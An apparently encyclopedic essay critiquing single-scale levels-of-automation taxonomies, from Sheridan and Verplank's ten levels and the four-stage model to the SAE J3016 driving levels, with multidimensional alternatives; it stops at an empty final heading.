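# Critiques of one-dimensional levels-of-automation taxonomies

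## What the levels-of-automation scales say and what they are used for

A levels-of-automation taxonomy is an ordered scale of how much of a task a machine does or decides. At the lowest level a person does everything, at the highest the machine does, and at the levels between, they share the work. Each step is called a level of automation (LOA), or often a "level of autonomy" in robotics and artificial intelligence. Two scales dominate. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew up ten levels for remote-controlled vehicles. SAE International, an engineering society that serves the car, truck and aircraft industries, defines six driving levels in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

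Critics object that autonomy varies in several ways at once, that people and machines depend on each other at every level, and that a level number doesn't specify who can control what. Judging these objections requires knowing what the scales say, which is harder to learn because most people cite a much shortened version of the original ten levels.

### The undersea study of 1978

In the 1970s, divers, crewed submersibles and teleoperators did the work on the seabed. A teleoperator is a remotely controlled vehicle with sensors, motors and often a mechanical arm. Divers were close to the greatest depths they could work at, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. Submersibles were expensive because they needed a pressure hull and life support. Teleoperators avoided both problems but were clumsy. Operators could not see well through them in murky water, the arms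 were slow compared with a human hand, and the link to the surface was subject to delay and noise. According to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory that was building its own undersea manipulator, the Office of Naval Research sponsored Thomas Sheridan's research at MIT on how computers might help.

Sheridan and Verplank wrote that engineers had neither the devices nor the understanding to build a robot that could do such jobs alone. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), a critique of the scale that also describes the original report closely, links the report's two main proposals to that admission. One proposal, levels of automation, was a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. The other, supervisory control, was an arrangement in which a person hands tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them.

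SUPERMAN, an experimental manipulator in Sheridan's laboratory, shows how this worked in practice. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and pressed a button to record the position, then recorded a half turn of the gripper, then told the computer to pull. If the arm met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the program repeated the turn; otherwise the nut was free. The operator could save the whole sequence under one button and run it again on any nut, whatever its orientation, and could take back control at once by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. The operator planned and monitored the task while the computer did the turning and a little of the deciding.

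Sheridan and Verplank's original table of ten levels runs over three pages, with columns for a description of the interaction, the functions of the human, and the functions of the computer. Arrows between the second and third columns show what the human or the computer must do before the other can continue. Sheridan and Verplank built the levels from a small set of behaviours: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party what happened. At level 1, the human gets the options, selects the action and starts it. At level 6, the computer selects the action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it.

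Johnson and colleagues redrew level 6 with the reporting functions of level 8 added, to show all the behaviours in one row. The human requests options, which the computer gets, and then asks for a selection, which the computer makes. Once the human approves, the computer starts, and afterwards it reports what was done if the human asks. Four of the eight boxes in the row describe the human's actions, although level 6 is above the middle of the scale. A footnote to the original table also allowed for variations besides the ten it listed.

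The table is titled "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step." Such a step might be, for example, choosing whether to close the gripper now. A dive contains hundreds of these steps, and the table does not require them all to be at the same level. Level 10 therefore means that the computer handles one step without the person, not that the vehicle can carry out a mission alone.

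### The ten-line list and the four stages

The version in common use comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It keeps the original's ten numbers but drops the two columns of functions, the arrows and the title. In substance, the scale is as follows.

| LOA | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
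| 2 | The computer offers a full set of alternatives |
| 3 | The computer narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked |
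| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

Different things change as the level of automation rises. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer gives the person. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person agrees, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. From level 7 to level 9 the computer does the same work, but the person knows less about it at each step. The oldest dispute about the list is whether such different kinds of change belong on a single scale.

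Sheridan (2000), in *Function allocation*, remarked that "surprisingly, the level descriptions as published have been taken more seriously than were expected." That same year, he co-authored the paper that published the short list. Johnson and colleagues, who quote the remark, suggest this happened because researchers had applied a table about one elementary decision to all the activity of whole teams of people and machines. Their explanation is plausible, since the short list omits the title that limited the table to one such decision.

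Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did more than reprint the levels, though. Every line of the list concerns choosing an action or carrying it out, which leaves no obvious place for a machine that only gathers or sorts information. They therefore divided what automation can do into four classes of function, usually called stages:

- information acquisition, which covers sensing and recording;
- information analysis, which covers combining data, inferring and predicting;
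- decision and action selection;
- action implementation.

Each stage has its own range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be at a different level in each. A collision-warning system on a ship, for example, might collect radar returns and identify vessels on a dangerous course without human help, then offer the officer on watch three possible turns and leave the steering to the officer. This system is near the top of the range in acquisition and analysis, at about level 3 of the list in decision, and at the bottom in action. A single number for the whole system would hide most of these differences. *What to Automate* (2013) distinguishes the type of automation, which is the part of human information processing that the machine supports, from the level, which is the division of control between human and machine.

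By 2000, the best-known defenders of levels had already given up the idea of rating each system with a single number. They kept an ordered scale within each stage, so a fair criticism of their position has to address those scales.

### The six driving levels

SAE International first issued its driving standard, known by its number J3016, in January 2014, and prepared the April 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The levels concern what the standard calls the dynamic driving task, roughly the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed and watching the road. In a line each:

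- **Level 0, No Driving Automation.** The person does all the driving, even if an emergency brake cuts in for a moment.
- **Level 1, Driver Assistance.** The system either steers or controls speed, as adaptive cruise control does, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2, Partial Driving Automation.** The system steers and controls speed together while the driver supervises.
- **Level 3, Conditional Driving Automation.** The system does all the driving within set conditions, and a person must be ready to take over.
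- **Level 4, High Driving Automation.** The system does all the driving within set conditions and gets the vehicle to a safe state by itself if something fails.
- **Level 5, Full Driving Automation.** The system does all the driving, without such limits on the conditions.

The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which a feature is designed to work. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 1 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on the next. The six levels depend on several variables, which raise further problems.

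Sheridan and Verplank ranked ways of making one decision, whereas SAE ranks features that keep driving for minutes or hours, by the role each leaves to the person. The levels of the two scales therefore don't correspond exactly. For example, no SAE level matches the veto at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, and their scale doesn't cover road conditions.

### Function allocation, supervision and control

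Function allocation means deciding which functions of a system go to people and which to machines. The classic aid is a list of what people do better and what machines do better, which the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up in 1951 for air traffic control. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do. An LOA scale adds degrees between fully human and fully automated, so a designer can, for example, let the computer propose a decision and the person approve it.

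The 1978 report deals with a form of allocation called supervisory control. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* divides the supervisor's work into six parts: planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Only intervening involves taking over. The operator who removed the nut with SUPERMAN did all the planning and programming before the arm moved, and a scale that covers only the moment of decision leaves out this work. Supervisory control can also produce jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of operators in such jobs.

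In early supervisory control, the designer fixed the division of work. Adjustable autonomy means changing what the machine may do on its own while the system runs. Johnson and colleagues list several near-synonyms, including sliding autonomy, dynamic task allocation and adaptive automation. The change can take two forms, which Sheridan's group distinguished in the 1970s. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when one hands the task to the other, as the SUPERMAN operator did by pressing the button and again by pulling the stick.

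Meaningful human control, a later idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, is a standard, whereas the other three terms describe arrangements. Its tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. A delivery robot waiting at a hospital entrance fails this condition if it stays put when an ambulance arrives because its program can't take account of the need to make way. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. A guard who has a stop button but no idea what the robot will do next does not meet this condition. Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls at every moment, so a highly automated system could in principle satisfy both.

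### Six uses of a scale

People have used these scales in at least six ways. Distinguishing these uses is helpful because an objection that rules out one may not rule out another.

The most modest use of a scale is to describe a system. SAE International claims only this use for J3016, which it calls "descriptive and informative rather than normative," and it lists clear communication and a useful shorthand among the purposes. A description is bad if two competent people put the same feature at different levels, or if features that differ in an important way end up at the same level, but not because it gives no advice.

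Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The designer considers a type and level of automation and asks first how it would affect the performance of the people involved, then how reliable it would be and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. The levels supply the options, and these criteria largely determine the choice among them. Some design rules don't depend on the level. The US Federal Aviation Administration standard *Automation* requires that users have an active role through meaningful tasks "regardless of the level of automation being employed," on the ground that people can't stay aware of a system's state by watching passively.

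The design procedure presupposes that levels help to predict human performance, which experiments can test. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) identifies four areas that automation affects: mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), complacency, and the decay of skills. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with a dynamic control task in which automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options together than when either did so alone. A rule that more automation gives better results would not have predicted this, though a finer scale, or one divided by stages, might predict better.

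A scale can also serve as a plan for development, with the top level as the goal. Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist who argues for keeping human control separate from automation, says the central goal of the ten levels was computer autonomy. Many people have used the levels that way, but his description fits the 1978 report less well. Sheridan and Verplank expected that computers would take over some human functions and so put greater demands on others, and that the need for good interaction between people and computers "will increase, not diminish." The order of the levels also does not by itself show that higher levels are better.

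Regulators need a way to say which systems a rule covers. SAE International lists answering questions of scope in laws and policies among the purposes of J3016, and its interview about the new edition, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), describes the standard as a sort of "Constitution" of driving-automation definitions. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation was using the six levels in its federal policy while the Senate was still working on a bill for self-driving vehicles. To define a rule's scope, the boundaries between levels have to be clear enough to apply, which they could be even if the levels predicted nothing about how drivers behave. But J3016 imposes no requirements, so a legislator who adopts its levels must still decide what each one requires of manufacturers or drivers.

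Finally, in adjustable autonomy, a level on the scale is a setting that can change while the system runs. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, forty people without prior experience did a simulated air traffic control task while also watching a gauge. How well they watched the gauge was the measure of workload that determined when the control task switched between manual and automated. Each person in the automated groups had help with one of the four stages. In one trial the computer only suggested the switch, and in the other it imposed it. Performance differed by stage and by whether the switch was suggested or imposed. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) considers such changes in groups of people and software agents where the lead passes back and forth.

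The dial is the most demanding of the six uses. A rough description can still be informative, but a running system needs exact rules for what the machine may do at each setting and for who may change the setting and when. The ten-line list partly specifies what the machine may do, but it doesn't cover who may change the setting or when, although who had the authority to switch made a measurable difference in the air traffic experiment.

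## Why autonomy does not fit on a single scale

Anyone who puts systems on one scale of autonomy assumes that, of any two systems, one is more autonomous than the other unless they tie. Critics of levels deny this. Their reasoning, pieced together from several papers, runs as follows:

1. A scale places every system above, below or level with every other system.
2. Systems differ in several attributes that bear on autonomy, and these attributes can vary independently.
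3. Nothing in the idea of autonomy fixes how much each attribute should count.
4. Therefore no single order of systems by autonomy exists.

Anyone can rank systems by choosing weights for their attributes and adding up the scores, as newspapers do when they rank universities. The argument is only that none of these rankings is better justified than the others as the order of autonomy. To answer this argument, a defender of levels has to show that the attributes rise and fall together, or else give a reason for one set of weights.

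### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, begin their list of misconceptions with the belief that autonomy is one-dimensional. They note that the word has two everyday senses. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when the French call a person who can live alone *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. One can exist without the other, since a region may make its own laws and still depend on money from the capital.

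They come apart in machines too. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do. Because a mistake might have ended the mission, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. The rovers therefore had a good deal of self-sufficiency and very little self-directedness. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to let a machine act freely in a situation that exceeds its abilities. Their diagram has four corners:

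| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | The machine is a burden on its operators | Under-reliance |

Even a machine in the top right corner, competent and free to act, can work badly with people because they can't tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. The engineer David Woods, who co-wrote the article, calls this "strong silent automation." How well people can understand a machine seems to be another attribute, which neither axis measures.

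A middling score on a single autonomy scale could describe a capable rover that its engineers hold back or an incapable one that they don't, and these problems need opposite remedies. Capability and freedom may usually go together, since people give more freedom to machines that have proved capable, and Bradshaw and colleagues advise designers to raise both in step. If every designer managed that, a single number would work quite well. But the two can separate, and the cases in which they do are the dangerous or wasteful ones.

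Johnson and colleagues find the same ambiguity in their redrawn level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's table, where the computer does all the work of the task but only at the human's direction. It scores six out of ten on the scale, although it is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency and has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness.

### Autonomy at which task?

How autonomous a machine is also depends on its task. In 2007, the US military's research agency held the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest in which cars had to navigate a course without a driver. Johnson and colleagues note that a car could be fully autonomous on that course but far from autonomous at a related task, such as going to the shop for groceries. Some of the losing cars could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. Calling them semi-autonomous means only that they couldn't do everything alone. They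 would be fully autonomous if the task were just to follow an empty road, and so would almost any machine if its task were small enough. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a thermostat, which controls a house's heating well by itself but would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

A defender of a single scale can reasonably answer that one should fix the task and the conditions before comparing two cars. That shows which car does better on a given course, but not which is more autonomous, because each car has a separate position on the scale for each task. If one car copes with traffic but not rain, and another with rain but not traffic, which one ranks higher depends on the test.

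Task-relativity thus adds to the already large number of attributes that a single scale would have to combine. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) recounts a list by the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who treated autonomy as the complement of dependence. An agent may depend on others for information, interpretation of that information, know-how, planning, goals, monitoring or skill, among other things. In his view, an agent can be dependent or autonomous separately for each resource it needs in order to perceive and act.

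### The machine that filters the options

A higher level of automation may not give the computer more power, even within a single decision. On the ten-level scale, the computer narrows the options to a few at level 3 and carries out its own suggestion at level 5 if a person approves. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power at level 3 if the person has no other way of knowing what the options were.

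Suppose a program reads 400 job applications and passes three to a manager, who picks one. She makes the final choice, but the program has already rejected 397 applicants without her seeing them. A second program suggests one candidate and sends the offer if she approves, but she can still read all 400 applications. The list places the second program two levels higher than the first, although it gives the manager more say over who gets the job.

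If the list ranks only who makes the final selection, as its defenders could fairly say, it puts the two programs in the right order but no longer shows how much of the outcome the machine determines, which is usually what people want to know when they ask who is in control. Johnson and colleagues similarly question whether starting an action counts for more than reporting one. They think it probably depends on how critical the action is and how important the reported information is.

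### Total and partial orders

A scale is a total order, meaning that it ranks every pair of things. Several independent attributes by themselves give only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, so they do not form a single scale.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide automation into four stages, each with ten levels. Two hypothetical systems differ in which stages they automate most. System A reads medical scans. It collects and interprets the images almost alone but leaves doctors to choose and carry out the treatment. System B is a drug pump. Nurses take the readings and type them in, and the pump then selects a dose and delivers it unless someone vetoes it within a short time.

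| | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action | Mean, equal weights | Mean, action counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4.75 | 4.2 |
| System B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

One system dominates another if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. A system at (8, 7, 6, 8) would dominate both A and B, so it would count as more automated than either, however the stages are weighted. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is higher at two stages and B is higher at the other two.

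An average can rank A and B, but the ranking depends on how each stage is weighted. A leads 4.75 to 4.5 with equal weights, but B leads 5.2 to 4.2 if action counts double. The two tie when action counts one-sixth more than each of the other stages, and B leads at any higher weight. Two hospitals could choose different weights without either being mistaken about what autonomy is. One worried about machines that act on patients has a good reason to weight action heavily, while one worried that doctors will stop reading scans properly has a good reason to weight analysis heavily.

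The averages are also doubtful because level numbers are ranks, which give the order of the steps but not the distance between them. No one has shown that going from level 2 to level 3 adds as much automation as going from 6 to 7, or that level 7 in analysis matches level 7 in action. Renumbering the action scale's eighth step as 10 and the two steps above it as 11 and 12 would keep every step in order, but B's equal-weight average would rise to 5.0 and overtake A's. Such renumbering doesn't affect dominance, which compares systems only within the same stage.

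If the levels at the four stages varied at random, dominance would rank only about 18% of pairs of different systems. The true share is probably higher because real systems are less random. For example, a machine that acts alone generally needs to sense something first. But many useful machines, like A and B, do a lot at one end of the process and little at the other.

### Whether a composite restores the order

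Degree of automation is the most developed attempt to supply the missing weights. By this measure, automation is higher when it has a higher level or covers a later stage. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends a model based on this measure against concerns about the model's usefulness in design raised by David Kaber, another human factors specialist.

The rule does rank some pairs of systems that dominance can't. For example, neither a system at (6, 2, 2, 2) nor one at (2, 2, 2, 6) dominates the other, because each is higher at one stage. But their levels add up to the same total, and the second system has more of its automation at a later stage, so any weights that increase from stage to stage rank it higher.

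The rule that later stages count for more, or at least never for less, is not enough to rank A and B. Weights of 1 for the first three stages and 1.1 for action satisfy the rule and put A ahead by 19.2 points to 18.8, but raising the action weight to 2 puts B ahead by 26 to 21. Ranking them requires deciding how much more the later stages count. Letting a later stage always outweigh all earlier ones combined would give a total order, but it would also rank a system at (10, 10, 10, 2) below one at (1, 1, 1, 3), which few people would accept.

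A composite score restores a full order only once it has exact weights, and those weights need a justification, which evidence could provide. If one weighting reliably predicted how badly people cope when the machine fails, for example, it would be better justified than the others for that purpose, and the premise that no weighting is privileged would be false there. A different weighting might still predict workload better. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the levels framework predicts much, and whether the existing data on human performance suit design decisions in complex workplaces. The ordering argument rules out a general-purpose ranking that needs no evidence, but it can't settle this empirical dispute in advance.

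### The Defense Science Board's advice

The Defense Science Board, an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, has also criticized levels of autonomy. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the Department of Defense to abandon the debate over how to define them. The Board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process."

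The task force objected mainly to roadmaps that treat each level as a milestone on the way to the next. It traced these roadmaps to popular versions of Sheridan's taxonomy. Sheridan had meant his levels to describe the state of interaction at a given moment in a mission, but planners read them as steps of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle stays at one level throughout. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people may keep one while the computer handles another, so a vehicle can be at several levels at once. The task force also thought that roadmaps led engineers to build functions into the machine and neglect the joint work of machine and crew, so that the services had to fill the gaps with extra staff.

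Its discussion of the Predator drone gives examples of problems that a roadmap recording only progress in the vehicle would have missed. The aircraft collected so much more data that the number of analysts needed to sort it rose by 30%, and only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. More broadly, demand for drone coverage had grown so far beyond what the systems were designed for that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol.

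The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with three views of a design, none of which produces a score. The first identifies which users, from the sensor operator to the mission commander, each automated function serves. The second follows the phases of the mission, because take-off may call for a different division of work from the hours of flight that follow. The third lists trade-offs, such as excellent performance in expected conditions against the ability to adapt to surprises. For example, a designer who makes a drone more efficient at following its plan has to consider whether it will still detect that the plan is out of date.

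Bradshaw and colleagues quote the Board at length to rebut their second myth, that levels give a scientific basis for roadmaps, and add seven objections of their own. Three concern the order itself: levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent, it isn't always clear which of two actions belongs at a higher level, and autonomy depends on context. The other four concern design and could hold even if a good order existed: levels make simultaneous activity look sequential, neglect teamwork, aren't centred on people, and give designers too little guidance.

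The Board supports this critique less fully than the quotation suggests. The same document describes autonomy as "a continuum from complete human control of all decisions" to broad delegation with only high-level supervision. The Board objected to discrete steps and to a single number for a whole vehicle, but it kept the idea that a system can have more or less autonomy. Its evidence was the judgement of experienced people and a set of cases, and it did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that did not. The advice had some effect, at least on paper. In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a briefing for the Pentagon's group on autonomy research, Bornstein (2015) listed the three-sided framework as part of its starting point.

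### What discrete levels lose

Christopher Miller's reply to Kaber (2017) makes a theoretical argument against discrete steps, which the Board also dislikes. Miller writes that the relationships between people and automation form a continuous space with many dimensions. Any scheme of levels divides this space into blocks and treats everything within a block as the same. His counterexample is an ordinary e-mail filter. He argues that assigning one level to the whole filter misrepresents what it does and how it interacts with its user, and that assigning a level to each information-processing stage of each component does too.

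An email filter may delete obvious fraud without showing it to the user, move doubtful messages to a folder the user can check, and leave the rest alone. Its relationship with the user is different in each case, so an average level of automation would not describe how it handles any actual message. If the filter also learns when the user moves messages out of the folder, the boundaries between the three cases shift from week to week.

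Miller accepts that discrete categories are valuable when they strip away detail that hides the underlying pattern. But he argues that researchers don't yet know enough about how people and automation interact to say which detail is safe to drop, so the better models that Kaber wants have to come before a good scheme of levels. Grouping different things into one category is a separate problem from ordering them. A continuous scale from 0 to 100 would remove the categories but still rank A against B, while a grid with four separate columns avoids that ranking but still groups different things in each cell.

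### Replacements with more than one dimension

Miller had proposed his own scheme in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005). It treats automation as a subordinate that a supervisor gives work to, and it has three dimensions. Abstraction is how broad a task the subordinate can take on. For example, "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" is broader than an order to book a particular flight. Authority is how far the subordinate can proceed without approval. Aggregation is how much of the supervisor's resources the subordinate can use. For example, an assistant might be allowed to spend $5,000 without asking, or only $100.

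Miller says that a system has more automation if any one of the three dimensions rises. Taken literally, this rule can imply that each of two systems has more automation than the other. This happens if one assistant plans whole trips but needs approval for each booking, while another only books flights but does so without asking. The rule makes sense only if the remaining dimensions stay the same or rise as well, which makes it the partial order described above. Miller doesn't claim that the dimensions are fully independent, and his main example has no overall level. In a drone flight over a target, the automation might need approval for take-off, have full authority over the route, and only recommend how to take the photographs.

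Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, also uses three dimensions in his book *Army of None* (2018). They are the task the machine performs, the relationship between person and machine during the task, and the sophistication of the machine's decision-making. The second is close to Miller's authority. Scharre's scheme also includes sophistication, which Miller's lacks, but leaves out Miller's resources. Task is not a quantity. Scharre compares a mine with a toaster, which both work by a simple switch and have no person in the loop once someone has set them, but whose tasks carry very different risks. Ranking tasks by risk would measure danger rather than autonomy.

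Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), uses two axes, human control and computer automation, to challenge the assumption that more of one means less of the other. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with little human control because there is no time for a person to step in. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano involves high human control and little automation. A mousetrap or a land mine is low on both. His goal for most complex tasks is to be high on both, and he cites surgical robots that let surgeons cut more precisely in hard-to-reach places. He also warns against too much automation or too much human control. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had no training in how to override an automated system that the manual did not mention. To prevent excessive human control, jet engines have interlocks that stop a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until the landing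 gear registers the ground.

Shneiderman's two axes, automation and human control, resemble self-sufficiency and the reverse of self-directedness. But his automation is what the machine actually does, whereas self-sufficiency is what it could do if allowed. The Mars rovers combined high ability with tight human control, which Bradshaw and colleagues count as a failure. The rovers do not meet Shneiderman's ideal either, though they might seem to, because their engineers kept control by leaving the automation unused.

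*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, reports that robotics researchers have widely found that people feel less in control as a robot becomes more autonomous. In one experiment it cites, more autonomy improved a robot's grasping but lowered the user's sense of agency. If this link is unavoidable, it counts against Shneiderman's view that control and automation are independent. However, feeling in control is not the same as having control, and the study describes a promising way to keep both control and automation high, in which users program the robot themselves and then let it work alone. The findings suggest that such designs are harder to achieve than Shneiderman's diagram implies, but not that they are impossible.

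Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, went through 500 research articles that mentioned autonomy. In 238 of them the word was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle." Of the 235 that stated or implied a definition, 178 meant what Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy, the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. They distinguish five further forms:

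- intentional autonomy, or how far the robot itself pursues goals;
- shared autonomy, where person and robot both do so;
- non-deterministic autonomy, which concerns how much people settled before the robot started;
- cognitive autonomy, which shows in apparent mental abilities such as moral judgement;
- physical autonomy, which shows in the robot's bodily behaviour.

A person's involvement and a robot's involvement are separate quantities, so they needn't add up to 100%. A remotely operated robot and a swarm of drones may both take up much of a person's attention, but only the swarm is also pursuing goals.

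Unlike the other schemes, this taxonomy offers an explanation for conflicting results. One study had found that people trust a robot more as its autonomy increases, and another that they trust it less. Kim and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because the first study varied how much a human intervened and the second varied how clever the robot seemed. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. *Toward RAPS* (2024), an early attempt to measure how people perceive the forms of autonomy, drafted fifteen questionnaire items and found that changes in how a robot talked to its users were related to cognitive, physical and operational autonomy together. People who work with a robot may not separate these forms as clearly as the taxonomy does.

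### Whether two or three axes are enough

The schemes all use more than one axis, but they differ on which ones. Writers on AI agents are no closer to agreement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that some levels are based on task performance, some on the agent's role and others on the user's role. If no list of dimensions is the right one, choosing a list is a judgement of the same kind as choosing weights.

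Adding a second axis does not solve the problem if that axis itself combines several attributes. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, use two axes with five levels each: automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does, and technical autonomy, meaning how independently it does it. The distinction is useful because two self-driving cars may both do all the driving, while one follows fixed rules and the other learns and exchanges data with other machines. But *Extended Creativity* (2025), which adapts the taxonomy, explains that each level of technical autonomy combines four attributes: how opaque the system is, how unpredictable its outputs are, how much it adapts, and how open it is to other systems. A system can be high on one of these and low on another. A neural network that no longer learns may be opaque but unable to adapt, while a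 thermostat with a simple learning rule may adapt but be fully transparent. Ranking those two by technical autonomy requires deciding whether opacity or adaptability counts for more.

Even if both axes were sound, the grid would give only a partial order. Its 25 cells form 300 pairs, and in 100 of those pairs one cell is higher on one axis and lower on the other, so neither ranks above the other. Adding axes describes systems better but leaves fewer of them that can be ranked against each other. A taxonomy with two or three axes therefore avoids the objection only by giving up the claim to rank every system, and only to the extent that each axis measures one thing.

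Without a single scale, people who compare systems lose a full ranking, which helps explain why the scale survives. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) cites the view that levels are vital for comparing systems, and *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) still describes autonomy as one sliding scale. But many comparisons don't need a full ranking. A hospital buying a drug pump can set a limit at each stage and reject any pump that exceeds one of them. A legislator can write a rule for every machine that acts on patients without a person's approval, whatever its levels in acquisition and analysis. The rule would cover the pump but not the scan reader, without anyone having to decide which is more autonomous.

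## What the SAE driving levels leave out

The six SAE driving levels also put several variables on one scale. Their standard, J3016, defines levels only for combinations that can be ranked, so it avoids the problem of the scan reader and the drug pump, neither of which ranks above the other. As a result, a level number leaves out many differences between driving features, including some that matter a good deal to the person in the driver's seat.

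### How a feature gets its level

SAE International sets the level by asking five questions about a driving feature:

1. Does it control either the steering or the speed?
2. Does it control both at the same time?
3. Does it also detect objects and events on the road and respond to them?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does it work only within an operational design domain?

The fallback is the response when something breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions the feature can handle. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

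| Level | Steering and speed | Events on the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A system at Level 1 controls either steering or speed, and a system at Level 2 controls both. A parking aid that steers into a space while the driver works the pedals is at Level 1, and one that also controls the speed is at Level 2. Adaptive cruise control is at Level 1 too, although it controls speed and leaves the steering to the driver.

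At Level 3 the system takes over watching the road. If a traffic-jam feature at this level reaches a crash scene it can't handle, it signals the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4 the system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself whenever one is necessary. A feature that can pull over only when the shoulder is empty stays at Level 3. SAE International does not allow calling it a "partial" Level 4 or giving it a fractional level such as 3.5.

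Each level gives the system everything it does at the level below and something more, so the levels rank features by how much of the driving the system does. But the ranking works only because other combinations of functions have no level of their own. For example, some Level 2 cars brake to a full stop if the driver no longer shows signs of supervising, which SAE International notes is similar to what some higher-level cars do when a person fails to respond. These cars are at the same level as cars that would keep driving.

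### A level belongs to a feature

A car's level changes with the feature in use, so the term "a Level 4 car" is clear only for a vehicle that always drives itself, such as a shuttle without a steering wheel. SAE International recommends wording that distinguishes a car equipped with a feature from a car that the feature is currently driving.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level, and that poor performance doesn't automatically change it. A Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 even if it encounters a road it can't handle. A person who has fallen asleep behind the wheel at Level 3 still has the role of being ready to take over.

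A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4 during road tests, even if a safety driver has to watch the road and intervene. This classification is useful to an engineer who wants to know what the company is building, but other road users depend on the safety driver, whose job is much like that of a driver at Level 2. The car's intended level doesn't indicate the risk that the safety driver will stop paying attention. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) recounts that Uber installed equipment to detect inattentive behaviour in its test drivers after a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018.

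SAE International leaves some functions out of the levels. Automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and lane-keeping assistance act only briefly in a dangerous situation, so they don't change the driver's role. Systems that only warn the driver are also excluded. A lane-keeping aid that steers a drifting car back has no level, whereas lane centring, which steers continuously, is at Level 1. This boundary is reasonable for a standard about who does the driving. However, a car with excellent emergency braking and a car with none can both be at Level 0, so the levels are unsuitable for comparing the safety of cars.

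### The edition in force in 2026

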